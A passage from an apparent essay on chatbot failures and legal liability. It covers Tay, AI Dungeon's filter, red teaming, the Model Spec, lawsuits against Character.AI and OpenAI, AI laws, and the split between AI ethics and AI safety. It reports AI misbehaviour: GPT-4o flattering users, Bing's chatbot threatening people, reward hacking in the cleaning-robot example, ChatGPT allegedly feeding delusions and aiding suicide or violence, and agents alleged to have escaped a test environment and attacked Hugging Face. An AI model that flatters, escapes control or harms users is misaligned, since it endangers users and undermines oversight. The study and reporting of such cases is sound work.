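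| Impostor effect | Gives unsafe guidance in a dangerous situation | Apple's assistant Siri, asked about drinking while on a strong painkiller, set an alarm for 10 pm, and the person concluded that it was safe to drink until then |

Dinan and colleagues use Tay as their example of a chatbot that produces harmful content. It is an odd choice, because many of Tay's most notorious tweets repeated what a user had just typed, which is closer to the "parroting" they associate with Eliza. MITRE's entry instead treats Tay as the target of an attack. The dialogue researchers and the security engineers each emphasised the part of the failure that they had the tools to prevent.

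The yea-sayer effect turned out to be the more important warning. Dinan and colleagues noted that a chatbot might agree with a user who talked about self-harm. They also imagined a companion that "always tells people what they most want to hear", and asked whether it would need regulating like a drug. Four years later, OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o without explicitly telling its testers to look for flattery.

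### AI Dungeon and rules for users

Companies can also tell users in advance what they may not do. This is fairer than complaining of misuse afterwards, because users know what the designer considers proper use. Meta required people who tried BlenderBot 3 to agree not to deliberately provoke it into making offensive statements. The agreement did not prevent the scandal, but Meta could cite it in its defense, and companies have since cited their terms of use in court.

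AI Dungeon was an early test of how far such rules could go. In this text adventure game, made by a small company called Latitude, players typed what their characters did and OpenAI's model GPT-3 wrote what happened next. OpenAI found that some players were getting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Wired was "not the future for AI that any of us want". OpenAI put pressure on Latitude, which introduced a filter in April 2021 to restrict its players.

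Latitude announced that its staff might read private stories that the filter had flagged. The filter was crude, and players found that it flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Many were angry that strangers could read stories they had considered private. Some complained that the game wrote sexual scenes they had not asked for. The Register reported on players whom Latitude had banned for stories that its own AI had generated.

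Players were to blame if they asked for such scenes. But players and software wrote these stories together, a few lines at a time, so Latitude could not fairly punish a player for a story's content without checking whether the player or the software had introduced it. That August, the company said it would stop penalising players for unpublished stories and would build "walls" to keep the AI from writing the forbidden material.

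Nothing suggests that Latitude or OpenAI had Tay in mind. The dispute shows that a company that sets rules for users needs a way to enforce them, which usually means surveillance when the conversations are private.

### Present practice

Large AI companies now use all of these safeguards together. Before a release, they also red-team the system, which means testers attack it as a hostile user would. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues called this an almost unexplored area for machine learning and named Facebook as the first company to set up an AI red team. However, MITRE's catalogue also lists an exercise by a Microsoft AI Red Team that year. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in 2023.

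Red teaming is designed to find what a malicious person can get from a chatbot. It is less suited to finding failures that affect people who mean no harm, such as the man who asked Bing's chatbot about cinema times. Trying to trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon, for example, will not reveal that it is too nice to everybody.

After release, companies also ban the accounts of people who break their rules. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on accounts it has closed, including some that it linked to state-backed hackers and propaganda campaigns. Bans make sense against users like these, who keep coming back for a purpose, but would have done little about the trolls who targeted Tay, since each needed only a few minutes and could easily have opened another account.

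Age checks, by contrast, treat users as people who may need protection from the chatbot. OpenAI announced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages in September 2025, within weeks of the lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old. The timing suggests that the lawsuit influenced OpenAI, but regulators and legislators were also asking about children. In October, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and gave news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons.

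Age checks can put work on the user. If OpenAI's system mistakes an adult for a teenager, the adult gets a more restricted chatbot until they prove their age. A teenager mistaken for an adult gets less protection.

OpenAI's public Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". According to the October 2025 version reproduced in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, separate usage policies tell people what they may do with the products, and safety protocols cover OpenAI's own testing and monitoring.

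Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec relied heavily on an order of priority. OpenAI's rules came first, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. In an earlier update, OpenAI described a section, "Stay in bounds", on balancing users' freedom against the risk of helping someone cause harm. Under an arrangement like this, a company can say that its model did what the user asked and that the request broke no rule.

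OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI still sets firm limits, and the model remains subject to human oversight. Within those limits, the model should serve what people value and ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of it. OpenAI's reason is that more capable models need judgment in situations that instructions do not cover.

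Treating instructions as only a sign of what someone values requires more of the model and arguably of OpenAI too. It weakens the excuse that the user asked for it, especially when the user is in despair. The model cannot be held accountable for its mistakes, so the company that trained it is responsible for its judgment. The Spec does not state this explicitly, and users still have duties under the usage policies.

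A published standard lets outsiders compare what a chatbot does with what its designer said it should do, but it does not guarantee that the chatbot will comply. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's standard already prohibited sycophancy, and about ten weeks later OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

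## Lawsuits and laws on harm from chatbots

People who sue over a chatbot rely on long-standing legal rules about careless conduct, dangerous products and misleading claims. A company does not owe anyone money merely for breaking its own standard, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which is not a law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, describes plaintiffs as applying familiar doctrines to a new situation. These doctrines break the question of blame into smaller ones, and a plaintiff who loses on one of them may get nothing, however badly the company behaved.

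### What a plaintiff has to prove

Suppose a railway's chatbot tells a passenger that no trains run on Sundays. She takes a shortcut across the tracks, a train hits her, and she sues.

She has to prove that the chatbot's answer caused the accident. In California, it must have been a "substantial factor", which it usually was not if she would have crossed anyway. The railway can reply that her own decision was a superseding cause, meaning a later act so unexpected that earlier causes no longer count legally. Courts have often treated suicides and crimes as superseding causes, but they generally don't when the later act was the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a night watchman who falls asleep on duty can't avoid liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar.

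If she claims negligence, she also has to show that the railway failed to take reasonable care and could have foreseen this kind of harm, though not necessarily her exact short cut.

The plaintiff can also claim that the chatbot was a defective product, and then she may not have to prove that the company was careless. California's courts have two tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the other, courts weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of a safer one. A missing warning can also make a product defective. But courts developed these rules for objects and have generally refused to apply them to services or to the ideas in a book, so a company may argue that its chatbot should be treated like a service or a book's ideas.

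The railway might also argue that the passenger misused the chatbot, since its terms allow only ticket purchases. In California, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A user's foreseeable carelessness only reduces the damages. If a jury puts the passenger's loss at $1 million and her share of the fault at 30%, she gets $700,000. At 60% she would still get $400,000 in California, but in Florida her negligence claim would fail, because a 2023 law bars most plaintiffs who are more than half at fault.

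Misuse in this legal sense is much narrower than the misuse companies complain about in press statements, because a user can break a company's rules in a way the company fully expected.

Most of what the public knows about the chatbot cases comes from complaints, which set out the plaintiffs' allegations. The defendant can respond with an answer, which gives its denials and defences, or ask the judge to dismiss the case. When deciding whether to dismiss, the judge assumes the allegations are true and considers whether the law would provide a remedy. If the judge refuses to dismiss, the case continues, but the allegations are still unproven. As of December 2026, no American court appears to have found after a trial that a chatbot caused a user's death.

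### Air Canada's chatbot

The clearest finding against a company comes from a very small case. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after the journey, and the airline refused to pay.

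Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, the tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this argument remarkable and said Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

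The airline also blamed the user, arguing that Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer because it included a link to a page with the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He found that the airline had been negligent and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt had clearly not misused the chatbot. It still refutes the idea that a chatbot can take the blame in place of its company, since a chatbot has no money and cannot appear before a tribunal.

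### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that the company had designed characters that were presented as real people, including a lover and a therapist, and had offered them to children without proper safeguards. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had links to the company and its technology.

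The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers users' right to receive what its characters say. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google, as ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025) reported. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from Garcia's side, called the ruling "thoughtful and nuanced".

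Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas in the conversations. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

This distinction favours plaintiffs. The company decided how to check ages long before Setzer typed anything, so a claim about that decision depends much less on what he said to the chatbot. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, describes a wider move in this direction, in which courts ask whether particular features resemble the warnings, defaults and safeguards that product law already covers, instead of whether software in general is a product. But the distinction will be hard to maintain at trial, because a character that talks like a lover is a design feature that reaches the user only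 as words.

No jury decided who was to blame in Garcia's case. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families, on terms they did not publish. The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims must share what is left with its other creditors. Bankruptcy does not automatically protect a co-defendant, so Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may matter more to later plaintiffs than it seemed to in 2025.

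### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's despair and that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide.

OpenAI answered in November that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death (Insurance Journal, 2025). OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. If the transcripts confirm them, these are serious points about whether ChatGPT caused the death.

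In its answer, OpenAI also argued that, to the extent that anything could count as a cause, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. Futurism reported that the company also called his use unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable and improper. OpenAI pointed out that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and prohibited users from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards.

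Of those five descriptions, "unforeseeable" would help OpenAI most in California, but it looks the hardest to prove. The company had written a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and had trained the model to respond to people who mentioned it. Dinan and colleagues had warned about such conversations in 2021. Both sides can use the 100 referrals, which show that a safeguard was working but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued.

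Even if a suicidal teenager broke a chatbot's terms of use, that is weak evidence that he was at fault. A rule against discussing suicide does little to protect suicidal teenagers, who are among the users least likely to follow it. California law also generally lets minors withdraw from contracts.

A defendant that leaves a defence out of its answer can lose the right to raise it later, so lawyers list every defence they might need. The misuse passage in OpenAI's answer is conditional, and the company's main argument was that ChatGPT had not caused the death. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said that the complaint had quoted selectively from the chats and that the court needed the full picture. The company had filed the transcripts under seal, out of public view. In a December update, the company added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the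 transcripts sealed.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, even Adam, for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to work. As with Tay, one side defines normal use by the designer's rules and the other by what the product readily does. A jury would have to choose between these views or divide the fault by percentage.

In early 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to handle twelve suits against OpenAI together, including the Raines', and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). There appears to have been no ruling in these suits on the misuse defence by December.

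The other suits apply these arguments to adults as well as children. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them from the plaintiffs' own motion. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of those five rely on negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a law meant to protect people counts as negligence. They cite a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. This is a bold use of the law, because the crime requires a deliberate act and presumably nobody at OpenAI intended these deaths.

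Allan Brooks, a Canadian, survived what he describes as a delusion that ChatGPT fed. In his complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), he alleges that the episode was "not a glitch or an unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate design. His lawyers were evidently answering in advance the defence that OpenAI could not have foreseen the harm.

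OpenAI also failed to pause a separate federal case over a murder-suicide. Judge Richard Seeborg doubted that a similar case in state court would resolve it, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. His order concerns where the dispute should proceed and does not decide who was at fault.

### When the user harms somebody else

In the suits over the Florida State University shooting, the user is accused of murder and the plaintiffs never used the chatbot. A gunman killed two people there in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida in May 2026. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about weapons and the campus. OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

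Joshi argues in the complaint that ChatGPT, and by extension OpenAI, "should have realized" where the user's messages were leading (Legal Reader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026)). Joshi also claims, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a second suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files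 lawsuit against Open AI*).

Whether OpenAI could have known depends on what counts as its knowledge. Probably no employee had read the conversations, but OpenAI's system had processed every message. A shopkeeper who sells a map to one person and a rifle to another cannot connect the two purchases, but the same person may ask a chatbot about both.

False alarms are a strong argument against a duty to warn. If a detector wrongly flagged only one harmless user in 10,000, a chatbot with 500 million users would have about 50,000 innocent people flagged, and staff would have to read their private conversations to check whether they were dangerous. AI Dungeon's players objected to much less than this. But while false alarms are a reason not to require reports to the police, they don't explain why the chatbot should keep answering, and a plaintiff who challenges the design can argue that it should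 have stopped.

The excuse also weakens once somebody tells the company about the danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that a former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation. Judge Harold Kahn then ordered it to keep the account locked until a hearing in May and to hand over the chat logs (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*). He had to decide only that OpenAI was able to prevent harm, not whether it had done anything wrong.

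In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court ruled on a similar division of blame, in the case of a man who was shot in a Walmart car park and sued over poor security. It held that the careless businesses could not reduce their share of the damages by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. The legislature changed this for property owners in 2023. A court might not extend the older rule to chatbots, and Joshi would have to prove negligence first, but the ruling follows the same reasoning as the watchman example.

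In other cases the user's intention may be in dispute. A suit from November 2026 alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband before helping her plan his murder (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). If that were proved, the designer would have contributed to her motive as well as her means, and she would look less like the trolls who came to Tay already intending to misuse it.

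### The suits brought by states

Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI in April 2026, and the state sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June. The state accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users and of aiding and abetting mass shooters, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the suits are separate but share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe, particularly to parents, when it was not. As examples, they say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. They also say it makes users dependent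 by flattering them and imitating human emotion. OpenAI says it has strong protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

A claim about misleading advertising largely avoids the question of whether the user was to blame. A state that can show OpenAI made false promises of safety may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and a teenager's breach of the terms of use doesn't affect whether an advertisement was false. But such a case can end in penalties without establishing who was responsible for the deaths that prompted it.

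California's suit, which ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported on 16 November, is about OpenAI's testing of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and involves no misuse. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of these agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The complaint also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

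The state argues in its complaint that talk of "rogue" AI hides the "simple truth" that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Miller and colleagues had made nearly the same argument about Tay. The state still has to prove what OpenAI knew and how flawed the test environment was.

| Case | What a court or tribunal has found | Status in December 2026 |
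|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline was negligent and had to pay | Decided in February 2024 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Nothing about what caused the death; most claims could proceed | Settled in January 2026; the company is bankrupt |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Nothing about cause or misuse | Grouped with other ChatGPT suits; no reported trial |
| Joshi's suit over the Florida State shooting | Nothing about fault | OpenAI has asked for dismissal; no reported ruling |
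| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Nothing about fault | Filed in June 2026; no reported judgment |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | Nothing about fault | Filed in October 2026; no reported judgment |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Nothing about fault | Filed in November 2026; no reported judgment |

### Laws that settle part of the argument in advance

Legislators can bar a defence by statute, as California did with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rules out both Air Canada's argument, as Rivers understood it, and the use of Matthias's responsibility gap as an excuse in court.

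AB 316 only prevents a company from blaming its machine. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and they can still blame other people, including users. The law would therefore not bar OpenAI's misuse defence in the Raine case.

A related law, SB 243, took effect the same day and covers companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide, and people injured by a violation can sue. A company that has to prepare for such conversations will find it harder to argue that they were unforeseeable.

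The European Union has gone further. Its new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so a European plaintiff will not need a ruling like Conway's. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other losses, but not for an insult, so Zoë Quinn would have had no case against Microsoft under it.

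The Directive answers several of the arguments about users and designers:

- In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The preamble says this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances.
- They must also consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm from that behaviour.
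- A third party's contribution does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, although the victim's own fault can.
- A company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability.

A court can also order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Outsiders never got Tay's logs, and withholding them would have counted against Microsoft in a case under the Directive. Plaintiffs still have to show damage, and the user's own conduct still matters, so OpenAI could plead something like misuse in Europe too.

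The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before any harm occurs. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, must assess the dangers of both this misuse and normal use. But most chatbots are not high-risk under the Act, and an amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported.

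The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make pictures of real people undressed, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. Users had asked Grok for such pictures, and Musk blamed the users. The AI Act regulates companies and organisations, and its definition of those who use AI excludes people acting privately. The Act therefore puts the duty on the designer and leaves private users mainly to the criminal law.

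In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would prevent developers from waiving this liability in their terms. A business that deploys somebody else's AI could be liable if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. This would cover a company that retuned a free model, as Chai did. Congress has not passed the bill.

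### SB 1047 and catastrophic misuse

Much of the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was also about how to divide blame between users and designers. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan and take reasonable care that a model did not cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

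Opponents said a company that makes a general tool should not be held responsible for the crimes of people who use it. Yann LeCun, who had complained of people "misusing" Galactica, warned that making developers liable for bad uses of their technology would stop its development. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and wanted the law to regulate the bomb rather than the motor. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune that no developer could predict every possible use of a model. She was particularly concerned about open models, which anyone can download and alter.

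This is Champandard's defence of Photoshop on a larger scale. It is stronger for open models than it was for Tay, whose tweets Microsoft published itself. The developer of an open model may not know who has downloaded it and cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's computer.

Supporters replied that the bill did not make developers responsible for every crime. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent a short list of disasters, and it excluded harm from information that people could easily get elsewhere. Wiener also argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary law, and that his bill gave new powers mainly to the attorney general.

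The bill did not depend on predicting every use, although Li's point about prediction is true. Leading developers were already testing whether their models could help somebody make a biological weapon, so they had foreseen that misuse. Ng's comparison also fits some models badly, because a company that runs a model on its own computers produces each answer and can refuse a request, while the maker of a motor takes no part in building the bomb.

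The standard remained a problem because in 2024 there was little established practice for such models, so nobody could say with much confidence what reasonable care involved. A developer could do everything its competitors did and still lose in court after a disaster. Wiener's supporters could answer that courts have always judged new technologies this way, but that might not reassure a company deciding whether to release a model.

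Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not rely on the argument about users' crimes.

California's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York followed with its RAISE Act in December 2025. Both laws penalize companies that fail to meet these duties, but neither gives victims a new right to sue when a criminal uses a model. The opponents of SB 1047 have so far largely succeeded on the point that LeCun and Li cared about most.

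Some bills would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from some suits when a professional, such as a doctor, relied on its AI, if the developer had disclosed how the system worked and where it failed. The professional would remain responsible for using it with care. In Illinois, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for mass deaths or very large losses, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

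American gun makers already have a protection of this kind. Since 2005, a federal law has blocked most suits against them over crimes committed with their guns, with exceptions, including for some defective products. Congress passed it because victims and cities had been suing under ordinary law. AI developers have no such general protection, so a court hearing a case about catastrophic misuse would probably start with the same questions about causation and foreseeability that Joshi's suit raises.

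## Chatbot failures in the dispute over near-term and catastrophic risk

The fight over SB 1047 concerned disasters that have not happened, and some researchers think such disasters get too much attention. Researchers who study the harms AI does now, such as discrimination and abuse, usually call their subject AI ethics, while those who study how more capable AI might cause a catastrophe usually call theirs AI safety. Both groups distrust AI companies, but they often work separately and sometimes accuse each other of wasting time.

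Early chatbot failures may have helped to divide researchers concerned with near-term harms from those concerned with catastrophic risk. A researcher who blamed Tay's tweets on Microsoft and its data might have gone on to study bias and corporate power, while one who saw a machine its makers couldn't control might have started to worry about more powerful machines. If so, the two groups should have explained the same failures differently before they drifted apart.

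### What each group wrote about Tay

The Future of Life Institute, which is on the safety side of the dispute, published Matt Scherer's essay on Tay. Scherer treated Tay as a failure of foresight and wrote that nobody who knew social media should have been surprised. Some Twitter users were already treating Tay as a forerunner of the Terminator.

He expected the law to give developers "some duty to safeguard" their systems against corruption by users, but he thought that duty would be hard to enforce because people in different places can build the parts of an AI system at different times, and a company can keep the system's workings secret. He came closest to discussing catastrophic risk near the end, when he said that blame would matter far more for an autonomous weapon than for a chatbot.

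Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI and worked at Microsoft, published an essay in The New York Times that June called "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem". She argued that worrying about superintelligent machines distracted people from the discrimination that existing systems were learning from their data. She also thought it mattered who designed the systems and who sat on company boards. Her main examples included a photo app that had labelled Black people as gorillas and software that American courts used to predict reoffending.

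Scherer and Crawford both held the builders responsible, Scherer for failing to anticipate their users and Crawford for failing to notice whom their data left out or misrepresented. These criticisms are compatible in Tay's case, and Caroline Sinders had in effect made both when she criticised the gaps in Microsoft's list of sensitive subjects. Crawford also accused people who feared superintelligence of causing a distraction, but that accusation did not depend on Tay.

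*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out a research programme that became a standard starting point for technical work on AI safety. The paper appeared within three months of Tay's failure but does not mention Tay. The researchers, most at Google and OpenAI, wrote about accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In an accident, a system built to serve its designer's aim does something harmful and unexpected.

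They explained the possible causes with an imaginary cleaning robot:

- The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. The designer's goal ignored side effects.
- It switches off its vision so that it cannot find any mess. It has satisfied the goal as written and defeated its purpose, which is called reward hacking.
- It throws away something valuable, because asking people about every object would take too long.
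- It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- It uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

The paper came closest to describing a case like Tay in a single remark about the last of these problems, distributional shift. It said that a language model might confidently write offensive text without recognising it as a problem.

Tay was an accident under this definition to the extent that Microsoft designed it badly. The trolls' part falls under security, meaning attacks on a legitimate system, which Amodei and colleagues listed as a separate subject, along with fairness. The paper divides Tay's failure among several fields, which may have encouraged specialists to ignore each other's part of it. But Amodei and colleagues were not hostile to research on present harms. They said they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, and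 warned that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could make the discussion "unnecessarily speculative".

### Bing's chatbot and the word "misaligned"

By the time Bing's chatbot began threatening people in February 2023, the two groups were well established and their vocabulary differed more. Within days, Evan Hubinger, who researches catastrophic risk, collected examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* (2023). "Misaligned" describes systems that behave in ways their designers did not intend, but the title also makes the chatbot sound like the aggressor.

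His argument was partly about the companies, though. He wrote that he was surprised "at how bad the fine-tuning done by Microsoft/OpenAI appears to be". Fine-tuning is further training that shapes the behaviour of a model already trained on a large body of text. He also raised a "scary hypothesis", that Bing's chatbot used a larger model and that such failures are harder to remove from larger models. If so, better fine-tuning might not have been enough, but Microsoft would still have had to explain why it released the chatbot.

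Readers made the case against Microsoft in the comments under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*. One argued that the company had skipped the training from human feedback that made ChatGPT polite, and later cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to train the model more before releasing it. Another called this "arrogant, dangerous incompetence" but found it somewhat reassuring, because it meant that the training method itself hadn't failed.

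The comments also quote Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, who said that "this angle of attack was a genuine surprise". The chatbot had been running for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, and he said nobody had complained of anything similar. But a user had complained about its rudeness on a Microsoft support forum in November 2022. Parakhin's word "attack", which Peter Lee also used in 2016, suggests the users were at fault, whereas Hubinger and his readers mostly blamed the companies.

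Critics of AI safety have long objected that talking about a machine's aims and temper hides what its makers did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that organisations may overstate how independently an AI acts and so obscure the human decisions behind it. Six weeks after the Bing episode, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, known for their work on the present harms of language models, made a similar point in reply to the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. They said that the harms came from the actions of people and companies, and that the builders should answer for what their systems produced.

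This is a fair criticism of Hubinger's title, since someone who reads only the title may well think the story is about a bad machine. It is also a fair criticism of a comment that called the chatbot "bloodthirsty and vicious". It is less fair to his argument, in which he named the companies and criticised their work.

Experiments offer little evidence on whether the word "misaligned" protects companies from blame. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories, participants blamed an AI that wanted power for itself no more than one carrying out a user's harmless request. But neither story included a developer, so the comparison cannot show whether a company's share of the blame would have changed.

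People who feared catastrophe also disagreed about how much Bing's behaviour proved. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk*, Karnofsky asked whether it was an early sign of the dangers he had written about, and answered "yes and no". His best guess was that the chatbot was acting out a kind of story it had seen before. *How good/bad is the new Bing AI for the world*, a forum post, welcomed the episode as a "great educational lesson" about what a more capable system might do. Someone else worried that people would instead conclude that Microsoft had fixed the problem and there was nothing to fear.

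One of Hubinger's readers observed that calling a failure a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than a fact, since someone else may see the same failure as a minor bug. This suggests that people's existing views shaped how they interpreted the failure of Bing's chatbot. If so, the split between the groups may be more a cause of their different interpretations than a result of them.

### How Tay fits into classifications of risk

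The argument over users and designers carried over into how researchers classify danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, reported that people commonly divided risks into misuse, in which someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, in which an AI behaves in unintended ways. Talk of misuse directs attention to a malicious person's motives and access to the technology, while talk of accidents directs it to an engineer's competence and caution.

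Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who both had ties to an Oxford institute that studied catastrophic risk, thought this left out too much because both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and competition that make harm likely even if one person behaves better. They wrote that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

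Their main example of incentives producing an apparent accident was an Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, but that engineers had turned off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

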